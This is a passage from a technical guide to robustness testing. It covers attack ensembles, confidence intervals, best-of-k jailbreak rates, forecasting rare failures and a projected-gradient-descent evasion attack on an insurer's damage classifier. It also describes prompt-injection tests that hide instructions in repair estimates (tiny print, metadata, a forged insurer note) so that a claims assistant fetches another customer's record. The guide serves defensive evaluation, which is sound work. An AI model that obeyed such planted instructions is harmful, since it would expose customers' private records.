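Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on 49 defended models whose outputs involve no randomness. For 48 of them it found a lower robust accuracy than the inventors had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. These four models all classify small colour images, and the attacker could change each value by about eight steps out of 255. The figures are percentages of test images that the model still classified correctly:

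| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.69 | 92.80 | 79.28 | 93.52 |
| APGD-CE | 61.74 | 59.09 | 39.99 | 89.48 |
| APGD-DLR | 59.54 | 33.61 | 32.34 | 0.00 |
| FAB | 60.12 | 31.19 | 79.28 | 0.00 |
| Square Attack | 66.63 | 64.22 | 20.44 | 35.82 |
| All four combined | 59.53 | 29.35 | 18.50 | 0.00 |
| Inventors' own figure | 62.5 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 31.4 |

A tester who used only APGD-CE would have thought Model 4 was the most robust, but it has no robustness. FAB had no effect on Model 3, whereas Square Attack, which uses the least information about the model, was the most effective.

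The ensemble often adds little to the best single attack. In the largest group tested, the best attack alone came within one percentage point of the combined figure for 21 of the 25 models. The main benefit of the ensemble is that the tester needn't guess which attack will work.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, lists each model's best known robust accuracy next to its AutoAttack result. The paper replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked set of attacks with an automatic search for a good combination, and likewise attributes AutoAttack's strength to the diversity of its attacks.

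The insurer would have to adapt AutoAttack because the standard version of APGD-DLR, which targets particular wrong classes, uses the fourth-highest score, and the damage classifier has only three grades. The basic version would work because it needs only three scores. The fraudster in the scenario sees neither parameters nor scores, so AutoAttack gives the insurer a worst case. To learn what the fraudster could do with 6,000 grades, the tester should add an attack that uses only the final grade, such as the boundary attack. This starts with a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original.

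### Combining results and deciding when to stop

Testers must combine the results of an ensemble of attacks input by input. An input counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it, since a real attacker needs only one that works.

Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 photographs and the classifier grades 900 correctly. Attack A makes it misgrade 300 of the 900, and attack B 250. Robust accuracy is (900 − 300) / 1,000 = 60 per cent against A alone and 65 per cent against B alone. The reported figure should count every photograph that at least one attack breaks. The tester compares the lists and finds 420 such photographs, so the robust accuracy is (900 − 420) / 1,000 = 48 per cent. Reporting the lower single-attack figure, 60 per cent, would leave out the photographs that only B breaks, and adding the two totals to get 550 would count some photographs twice.

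The report should specify which inputs the percentage covers. In the HEART library, "robust" performance is measured on all inputs, which here gives 48 per cent. "Adversarial" performance is measured only on the inputs that the model got right before the attack, which gives 480 / 900, or 53 per cent.

The lists also show what each attack contributed. A and B share 300 + 250 − 420 = 130 photographs, so A alone broke 170 and B alone broke 120. Adding B therefore lowered the robust accuracy by 12 percentage points. The tester can continue in the same way with further attacks:

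| Attack | Photographs broken | Not broken before | Total broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 300 | 300 | 60.0% |
| B | 250 | 120 | 420 | 48.0% |
| C | 280 | 25 | 445 | 45.5% |
| D | 190 | 4 | 449 | 45.1% |
| E | 310 | 2 | 451 | 44.9% |

E breaks more photographs than any other attack but adds almost none to the total, because the other four had already broken nearly all of the same ones. The tester could save time by running each new attack only on the photographs that earlier attacks failed to break. The total would be the same, but the tester wouldn't learn how strong E is by itself or whether it could replace the other four in the next round of testing.

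A workable stopping rule is to end the search when two consecutive attacks of different kinds each lower the robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Here the tester would stop after E. The tester can also stop as soon as the classifier fails its acceptance criterion. If the insurer requires 50 per cent, the classifier fails at B and the tester can stop there, although further attacks may help the developers find the cause.

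The rule needs care when the result is close to the criterion. If the insurer requires 45 per cent, the classifier passes after D and fails after E, so even a tiny gain matters. The tester should then keep running attacks until the classifier fails or no planned attacks remain, bearing in mind that the choice of photographs alone could shift the result by more than that gain.

The most important part of the rule is that the attacks be of different kinds. If a tester had run only APGD-CE and close variants of it against Model 4 above, the variants might have added nothing, and the search would have ended with a robust accuracy near 89 per cent instead of zero. The set should include at least one attack that doesn't use gradients and one adaptive attack. The tester should also check that each attack works on an undefended model, since an attack can add nothing simply because its code is faulty.

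The same method works for documents. The tester can take 50 ordinary repair estimates and make three versions of each, with the instructions hidden, for instance, in tiny print, in the file's metadata or in a forged note from the insurer. An estimate counts as broken if any of its versions makes the system fetch another customer's record.

### Average and worst-case results across attack types

AutoAttack runs several searches for the same type of change, but a claimant could also warp the photograph, shift its colours or compress it. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended image classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types included limited changes to pixel values, colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic distortions and changes made through JPEG compression.

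Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so plain accuracy would be difficult to compare. Dai and colleagues therefore used a competitiveness ratio:

Competitiveness ratio = 100 × accuracy of the tested model under an attack / accuracy of a reference model trained against that attack

A model that gets 40 per cent right where the reference model gets 50 per cent scores 80. The best model scored 67.76 averaged over all 180 attacks, but when each model was scored only on the attack it handled worst, the highest score was 3.30. Each of the 16 models did worse than random guessing on its worst attack.

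The models also rank differently on the two scores. The three with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on the average score, and they had the lowest accuracy without an attack. In separate experiments, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the models became weaker against elastic distortions. Extra training data raised the average score and left the worst-case score about the same. A developer who measured only the average would have counted both changes as improvements.

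These results come from one dataset of small images, and none of the models had trained on all nine types. A set of 180 attacks also gives each model many chances to do badly. But the gap also appears outside this benchmark. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an independent researcher's framework for automated testing, reports a 23.5-percentage-point difference between average and worst-case robustness on leading models.

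Robust accuracy against the worst attack type can still understate the danger. In the insurer's example, suppose attack A changes pixel values and attack B warps the image. The average robust accuracy is 62.5 per cent and the worst is 60 per cent, but it falls to 48 per cent if a claimant can choose the more effective attack for each photograph. The tester should report the result for each type separately, so that developers can see where the classifier is weak, and apply the acceptance criterion to robust accuracy against an attacker who can choose among all the types that the scenario allows.

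### Quick screening measures

Running so many attacks takes time, and several measures are meant to be quicker. *RDI* (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Robustness Difference Index, which Talluri calls the Robustness Diagnostic Index. It can be calculated from ordinary test images alone, without running any attacks.

A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, shortly before it decides on a class. The index measures how neatly these features fall into groups. The tester sorts the images by the class that the model assigns to them and finds the centre of each group. *Within* is the average distance from an image's features to the centre of its group. *Between* is the average distance from the groups' centres to the centre of them all. Then:

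RDI = (between − within) / the larger of the two

The index ranges from −1 to 1. If *between* is 8 and *within* is 2, it is 0.75. If the groups spread out until *within* is 6, it falls to 0.25. The idea is that images in tight, well-separated groups lie further from the boundary with another class, so an attacker has to change them more.

Song and colleagues compared models on five image datasets and one speech dataset, and found that the index rose with accuracy under attack on each dataset. Calculating the index took an average of 4.4 seconds, compared with 133 seconds for a PGD attack. Talluri reports a rank correlation of at least 0.81 between the index and AutoAttack. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that the two put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order.

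That is good enough to help the insurer choose which of 20 candidate classifiers to attack first, but not to decide whether a classifier passes. The index has the same value whether the attacker may change each pixel value by one step or by eight, so it can't show whether the classifier meets a criterion for either. It also measures distances between features, not between photographs, so two classifiers can have the same index even if a little retouching moves the features much further in one than in the other. And a low score doesn't give the developers any altered photographs to study.

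ISO/IEC takes a similar position on measures of how well a model separates its classes and on measures of curvature, which assess how simple the shape of its outputs is. Testers should use them to compare models, not to judge robustness in absolute terms. Even these comparisons may become less reliable if developers train for the score. Song and colleagues suggest building the index into training to make models more robust with little extra computation. A classifier trained that way could earn a high index without becoming any harder to attack, and testers would discover this only by attacking it.

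## Deciding how many inputs, attempts and repetitions to run

After choosing the attacks, the tester has to decide how many times to run them. In the insurer's test, the 500 trials came from 50 hostile estimates submitted ten times each. The tester could instead have submitted 500 different estimates once each, or one estimate 500 times. Each of these plans has 500 trials but measures something different.

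### Targets, attempts and repetitions

*Targets* are the separate things an attacker tries to break or use, such as photographs, repair estimates or forbidden requests. Testing more targets gives better evidence about untested ones. *Attempts* are the tries an attacker gets at each target. One success is enough, so extra attempts can raise the success rate but not lower it. *Repetitions* are runs of the same input whose verdicts the tester averages. More repetitions reduce random variation in the estimate without systematically raising or lowering it.

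The same ten submissions count as attempts in the insurer's figure of 40 per cent of estimates and as repetitions in its figure of 6 per cent of trials.

A comparison between two attacks can be worthless if one gets more attempts than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. One jailbreak scored 89 per cent and the other 31 per cent, but the higher score was based on the best of 392 responses to each request and the lower score on a single response. A request that produces a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one in 392 responses.

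### Exact intervals and runs without a success

A success rate from 50 estimates is only an estimate of the rate for all similar documents. The tester should therefore report a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 per cent of repeated tests. For *x* successes in *n* independent trials, the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, has these limits:

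- Lower limit: the rate at which the chance of *x* or more successes is 2.5 per cent (zero if *x* = 0)
- Upper limit: the rate at which the chance of *x* or fewer successes is 2.5 per cent (one if *x* = *n*)

Standard statistical software solves these equations. For 20 broken estimates out of 50, the interval runs from 26 to 55 per cent. One out of 50 would meet the insurer's acceptance criterion, but the interval runs from 0.05 to 10.6 per cent, so the assistant could pass even if attacks could break one in ten such estimates.

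Many reports use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of trials. If no attempt succeeds, this interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the attack never works. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with 100 trials that 95 per cent intervals of this kind contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. A tester deciding whether a system is safe enough can reasonably accept the extra width in return for the exact interval's guaranteed coverage.

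When no trial succeeds, the tester usually wants only an upper bound. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a success is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent bound:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Fifty trials without a success give a bound of 5.8 per cent. To put the rate below 1 per cent, the tester needs 0.99^*n* to be no more than 0.05. At 298 trials it is 0.05004 and at 299 it is 0.0495, so the answer is 299. A single success raises the requirement considerably:

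| Successes observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |

The tester has to choose a row's plan in advance, for reasons that come up under early stopping below.

The bound applies only to further attacks from the same source as those tried. It also assumes that each trial is an independent draw from that source. If the tester wrote all 299 estimates with the instructions in tiny print, the bound doesn't apply to a garage that forges a note from the insurer.

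*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much new attacks can raise the measured success rate. CAISI used indirect prompt injection to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers then developed new attacks against that model on one set of tasks, and the best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks the testers had held back. Thousands more runs of the old attack would only have measured the old attack's success rate more precisely.

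### Success within *k* attempts

If each attempt on a target succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

Chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 1 per cent chance on every attempt, 100 attempts succeed 63 per cent of the time. But an average of 1 per cent can also come from a tenth of targets that fall on 10 per cent of attempts and nine-tenths that never fall. The two systems look identical after one attempt per target, and very different after 100:

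| Attempts per target | Targets broken if each attempt has a 1% chance | Targets broken if a tenth have a 10% chance and the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10.0% |

When CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, the repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had a 57 per cent chance of working on each attempt, all of them would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. Some attacks must therefore have had a much lower chance than average.

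Chouldechova and colleagues produced a similar effect by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. They sent 100 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model. The success rate for a single response stayed around 20 per cent at all but the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose with temperature, because higher temperatures gave a small chance of success to more requests that had almost none before.

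Repeating a request can therefore be enough to get a harmful response from a model that seems safe. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 in their original wording, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, their model-based judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for 25 of the 50 requests. A cruder keyword check counted all 50 as successes, because false positives also accumulate over attempts.

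The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a rewriting attack with up to 25 responses per request scored 32 percentage points higher than a story-based attack with one response. When both had five responses, the rewriting attack scored 50 points lower. For that second comparison, the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

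A report should give the number of targets, the attempts on each, and the share broken at several values of *k* up to the attacker's budget. It should also list the successes for each target, because a reader can't recover them from the average. Comparisons between attacks should use the same *k* and preferably similar amounts of computation, since an attempt may take far more computation in one attack than in another. The formula above also assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from earlier attempts. A garage that revises its estimate after each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

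To measure how reliably an attack works, *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all *k* attempts succeed. An attack with a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt has only a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten. This measure helps testers judge whether a demonstration will repeat, but it would make the claims service look safer with every extra attempt.

### Predicting larger attacks and rare failures

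The tester can estimate success at smaller budgets from the attempts already made. If a target fell *c* times in *n* attempts, and *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimate for *k* attempts is:

1 − *C*(*n* − *c*, *k*) / *C*(*n*, *k*)

If an attack succeeds against a target in two of *n* = 10 submissions, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* = 3 submissions is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent. The tester averages this figure over all targets. The formula does not work when *k* exceeds *n*, so estimating success for more submissions than were tested requires a forecast.

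For any one target, the chance of remaining unbroken after *k* attempts falls exponentially. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the target's chance of remaining unbroken halves about every 69 attempts. Across many targets, however, the share still unbroken often falls much more slowly, roughly following the power law *a* × *k*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants. With *b* = 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve that share.

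Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference using attempts on 159 harmful requests to several models. Easy requests succeed early, so a growing proportion of those remaining are hard, and the average success rate rises more slowly. One Llama 3 model did not follow the power law because every request succeeded within the attempt budget, so there was no group of very hard requests.

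Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this variation between targets to make forecasts. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the success rates of individual requests. One of its parameters, α, describes how many targets have a very low chance of falling. If *n* attempts break a share *S* of the targets, the forecast for a larger number *N* is:

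Share broken after *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − *S*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Suppose 100 attempts break 60 per cent of targets and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84 per cent.

Across three attacks, two models and two judges, Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each target's observed rate is its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. This method underestimates the risk because it assumes that an attack that failed 100 times against a target will never succeed against it. They also found that one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

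In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the fixed power law and finds that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts increases, so a forecast far beyond the data depends on the model chosen. A tester should report forecasts separately from measured rates and should not pass a system on a forecast alone.

A deployed service also meets many different inputs, most of them only once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the most dangerous input among tens of thousands from a few hundred. They measured each input's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. For rare behaviours, they often calculated this from the probabilities that the model assigned to a particular harmful text, which avoids millions of runs. They then took the ten most dangerous inputs and extended the trend:

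−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*d*)

*Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one input in *n* exceeds, and *c* and *d* are constants fitted to the data. Suppose one in 100 hostile estimates has more than a one-in-a-million (10^(−6)) chance of leaking a record, and one in 1,000 has more than a one-in-10,000 (10^(−4)) chance. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and does so again with each further tenfold increase in *n*. At 100,000 estimates it is 6 × (2/3)³ = 1.78, so the worst estimate is forecast to have a 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7 per cent, chance of leaking a record.

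In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 per cent of forecasts based on 900 inputs came within a factor of ten of the true worst risk among 90,000 inputs. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 per cent came that close, and 34 per cent of all the forecasts were too low.

The insurer can use such forecasts to anticipate failures that a small test would miss, but they are too rough to confirm that a strict limit is met. They depend heavily on ten inputs and assume that the inputs in use resemble those in the test. The attackers in the study also did not adapt to the model's answers. The insurer may be unable to get output probabilities from its rented model, and would then have to estimate very small chances from repeated runs.

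### Correlated trials and the value of repetition

Ten submissions of one estimate usually tell the tester less than single submissions of ten different ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. For *n* independent targets with *r* repetitions each:

Variance of the average success rate = (*B* + *W*/*r*) / *n*

*B* is the variance between the targets' true success rates, and *W* is the average variance between repeated runs of the same target. Repetitions reduce only *W*'s contribution to the total variance. If the targets' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Two repetitions reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

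In that example, the standard error (the typical sampling error) is 4.5 percentage points for 50 targets run ten times each and 2.2 points for 500 targets run once each. Adding targets is therefore usually a better use of 500 runs than repeating them, unless new targets are expensive to create or the attacker can make repeated attempts.

Lowering the temperature would also reduce the variation between runs, but Miller advises against it because it can change the average result and increase the variation between targets. The insurer should test the assistant at the temperature customers get.

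A common mistake is to calculate a confidence interval as if all 500 runs were independent. With 30 successes, this gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But if three inputs succeeded all ten times and the other 47 never did, the result is equivalent to three successes in 50 independent runs, and the standard error is 3.4 points. In one of Miller's examples with real data, allowing for related questions tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

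The simplest remedy is to record one result per target, such as whether any of ten attempts succeeded, and calculate the exact interval from the 50 results. This works only if the targets are independent. If the tester wrote all 50 targets from five templates, attacks on targets that share a template may succeed or fail together.

*A Calibrated Instrument* deals with this by resampling whole groups of related trials, but five groups would be too few for a trustworthy result. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for groups also gave intervals too narrow in small tests, while a Bayesian model of the groups worked well. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend explicit models that separate the sources of variation. For the insurer, writing more templates is better than relying on any of these corrections.

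### Comparing versions and making many comparisons

Showing that a new version is safer can take more targets than testing either version alone. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. For 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the approximate number of separate targets for each version is:

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

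The insurer needs 79 estimates per version to detect a fall in the share of broken estimates from 40 to 20 per cent, and 746 to detect a fall from 6 to 3 per cent. With 50, it would often miss either improvement.

Running both versions on the same targets usually helps, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. In one of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance of the comparison by a third. Suppose 20 of 50 estimates break the old assistant and 12 break the new one. Nine break both, 11 break only the old version, and three break only the new one. The comparison depends on the 14 estimates that break only one version. If the versions were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur 5.7 per cent of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not quite significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

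When the number of targets is fixed, repetitions can still make smaller differences detectable. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. A comparison between system versions should also include adaptive attacks on the new version, since the developers may have blocked only the earlier attacks.

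Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one will look safer than it is. If the insurer tries 20 filters that each let through 1 per cent of attacks, and runs 299 independent trials on each, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one filter will block every attack. Choosing that filter and reporting its bound as "below 1 per cent" would be misleading. The insurer should test the chosen filter again with fresh trials.

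The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers two corrections for comparisons between versions and applies them to every comparison, including any the tester might prefer not to report. Both start from the *p*-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the versions are equal. For example, five comparisons might have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4.

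Holm's method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. It accepts two differences here, and limits the chance of any false alarm to 5 per cent. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted differences. It finds the largest *p*-value no greater than its rank times 0.05/5, and accepts that difference and all those with smaller *p*-values, which makes four here. Holm's method suits a public claim that a version is safer, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for leads.

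The overall pass decision doesn't need such a correction if the system must meet every criterion. A system whose true rate is too high in one scenario can pass overall only if it passes that scenario's test by chance, and each test already limits the probability of this to 5 per cent.

### Stopping early without spoiling the result

Extending a test after a failing result makes a false pass more likely. Suppose the insurer plans 299 trials, sees one success and extends the test to 473, the number in the table for one success. If the true rate is exactly 1 per cent, the chance of a false pass rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent, because the assistant gets a second opportunity to pass. Allowing further extensions would raise it again.

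Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a method that lets the tester choose each new case in light of earlier results and stop at any time. It tests two null hypotheses, which are claims that the evidence may reject:

- **The model's null hypothesis:** the system meets the required pass rate on every sufficiently large group of inputs. Rejecting it means that the system has a failure mode, a group on which it falls short.
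- **The auditor's null hypothesis:** the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of *m* trials and keep selecting groups on which the system falls short. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The evidence against each hypothesis is an e-process, a running score that starts at 1 and behaves like the money of a gambler betting against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the score's expected value is never more than 1, whatever stopping rule the tester uses, so the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the tester can reject the hypothesis as soon as the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

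Suppose the insurer requires the assistant to withstand 95 per cent of hostile estimates, and the tester bets that the true figure for some group is 80 per cent. After each trial, the tester multiplies the score by the probability of the result under the bet divided by its probability under the requirement:

- Failure: 0.20 / 0.05 = 4
- Pass: 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.842

At a true pass rate of 95 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the bet is fair. Three failures in nine trials are enough to reject the requirement:

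| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Score | 0.84 | 3.37 | 2.84 | 2.39 | 9.55 | 8.05 | 6.78 | 5.71 | 22.82 |

If the third failure had come one trial later, the score would have been 19.2 and testing would have continued. When the true pass rate is 80 per cent, the method needs at least 21 trials on average.

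Passing takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this kind can usefully reject the auditor's hypothesis before trial *m*, because the auditor might still find a failure mode. From that trial on, the tester keeps a second score, betting that the pass rate is higher than required. If the tester bets on a pass rate of 99 per cent, each pass multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95 = 1.042 and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. An assistant with no failures needs 73 passes to reach a score of 20, and one failure adds another 39. With *m* set at 100, the assistant can pass the test at trial 172 at the earliest.

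Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on science questions, adding artificial weaknesses in chemistry. An ideal auditor who already knew the weak group could reject the model's hypothesis after 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who learned where to look took longer but did much better than those who followed a fixed sampling plan. Auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode because their strategies were too weak to find it.

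The second experiment used a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall, but only 58 per cent in its worst category. When the required agreement rate was 83 per cent, the best adaptive method learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer notes than every other approach except one that knew those categories from the start.

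These experiments tested for weak groups among ordinary inputs, so the insurer would have to define the groups carefully before applying the method to attacks. A group could be all estimates with hidden instructions in the file's metadata, and the tester would draw new examples from it at random. A single estimate refined over 200 attempts would not qualify, because its failures are weak evidence of the group's pass rate, though it would still prove that the assistant can leak a record.

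## Testing the integrity of classifiers and scoring models

In the main evasion scenario for the damage classifier, a claimant retouches a photograph of minor damage so that the classifier grades it "moderate". The insurer wants to know how often this works, and whether a low success rate reflects a strong classifier or a weak test.

### An evasion test of the damage classifier

The tester first measures a baseline on unaltered photographs. Suppose the classifier grades 380 of 400 new photographs of minor damage correctly and the other 20 as moderate. Claimants would profit from those 20 errors without retouching anything.

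The tester then sets the perturbation budget, which here allows a change of up to four steps in each pixel value on the scale of 0 to 255. The 380 correctly graded photographs go through three attacks:

- The white-box attack uses the classifier's parameters.
- The query-only attack sees only the grades. It may use 6,000 of them per photograph, which is as many as the fraudster could collect in a month.
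- The transferred attack comes from a substitute classifier that the tester trains on other pictures of damaged cars.

Finally, the tester takes the worst result for each photograph. The results might look like this:

| Attack | Photographs broken, out of 380 | Share of all 400 graded moderate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| Transferred | 20 | 10% |
| Query-only | 76 | 24% |
| Either of these two | 84 | 26% |
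| White-box | 152 | 43% |
| Any of the three | 160 | 45% |

The acceptance criterion for this scenario applies to the 26 per cent, because the fraudster doesn't have the parameters. The 45 per cent shows what could happen if the parameters leaked or someone invented a better query-only attack. These figures assume the insurer used adversarial training (training on attacked photographs). Without it, the white-box attack would probably succeed on almost every photograph.

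A poor substitute model can make a transferred attack look harmless. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, define the transfer rate as the share of inputs fooling the substitute that also fool the target. If 320 altered photographs fool the substitute and 20 of those also fool the target, the rate is about 6 per cent. The tester should try several substitutes before concluding that attacks don't transfer.

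All three attacks can run on a private copy of the classifier, provided that it resizes and compresses photographs as the live service does.

### Projected gradient descent

The white-box attack has to solve an optimisation problem. For a photograph *x*, it looks for a change δ that does the following:

Minimise *L*(*x* + δ, "moderate")

subject to −ε ≤ δ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ *x* + δ ≤ 255 for every pixel value

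Here ε is the perturbation budget and *L* is the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to "moderate", so a probability of 5 per cent gives a loss of 3.0, and 60 per cent gives 0.5. This is a targeted attack because the claimant wants a particular wrong grade. In an untargeted attack, any wrong grade would do, so the attacker maximises the loss for the correct grade instead.

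Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the change in small steps:

1. Start from the original photograph, or from a random change within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the scale. This is the projection.
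5. Repeat from the second step, and keep the best photograph found.

As a formula, with "clip" for the projection, each round is:

δ ← clip(δ − α × sign(gradient of *L*))

With a budget of four and a step size of three, two rounds might change three pixel values like this:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 254 | 60 |
| Round 1: after the step | 123 | 257 | 57 |
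| Round 1: after the projection | 123 | 255 | 57 |
| Round 2: after the step | 126 | 258 | 60 |
| Round 2: after the projection | 124 | 255 | 60 |

The third value goes down and then back up because the gradient changed as the rest of the photograph changed. An attack that takes one large step, such as the fast gradient sign method, can't make such corrections.

### Fixed budgets, smallest changes and robustness curves

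PGD is a fixed-budget attack, meaning it looks for the most damaging change within a given limit. A minimum-change attack looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that researchers usually report a success rate for the first kind and the mean or median size of the change for the second, which makes the results hard to compare.

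A robustness curve puts minimum-change and fixed-budget attacks on the same scale by plotting robust accuracy against the budget. A minimum-change attack supplies the whole curve in one run, because an attack that succeeds on a photograph with a change of three steps also counts as a success at every budget of three or more. With a fixed-budget attack, the tester can use binary search to find the smallest budget that works on each photograph, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) did. If the attack succeeds at eight steps and fails at four, the tester tries six, and so on.

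Two invented classifiers show why one point on the curve isn't enough:

| Budget (steps out of 255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of A | 95% | 90% | 80% | 55% | 10% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy of B | 85% | 80% | 74% | 55% | 35% | 5% |

A and B would score equally in a test at four steps. A is more accurate on ordinary photographs and against tiny changes, but its accuracy collapses at eight steps, where B still gets a third right. An insurer that can't be sure how much claimants will alter their photographs might prefer B.

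The curve can also reveal a faulty test. An attacker who may change every pixel value by up to 255 steps could replace the photograph with a different one, so robust accuracy should fall to zero. In AttackBench, one library's version of an attack succeeded on only about 40 per cent of small images even with no limit on the change. A tester who saw such a result only at a limit of four steps might have thought the classifier was robust when the attack was faulty.

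### Four causes of false comfort

**Gradient masking** occurs when a model's gradients no longer point towards the input changes that would fool it. Gradient-based attacks such as PGD then fail even though such changes exist. Some defences mask gradients by design, but it can also happen by accident. Talluri describes work by Li and colleagues (2025) on TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary and attacked inputs. With some batch sizes, learning rates and other settings, TRADES produced models with masked gradients, which looked more robust than they were.

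To detect gradient masking, the tester compares attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. On the damage classifier, the query-only and transferred attacks succeeded on eight photographs where the white-box attack failed. A few such cases are normal, but 80 would have been reason to suspect masking, because a white-box attacker has more information and should do better.

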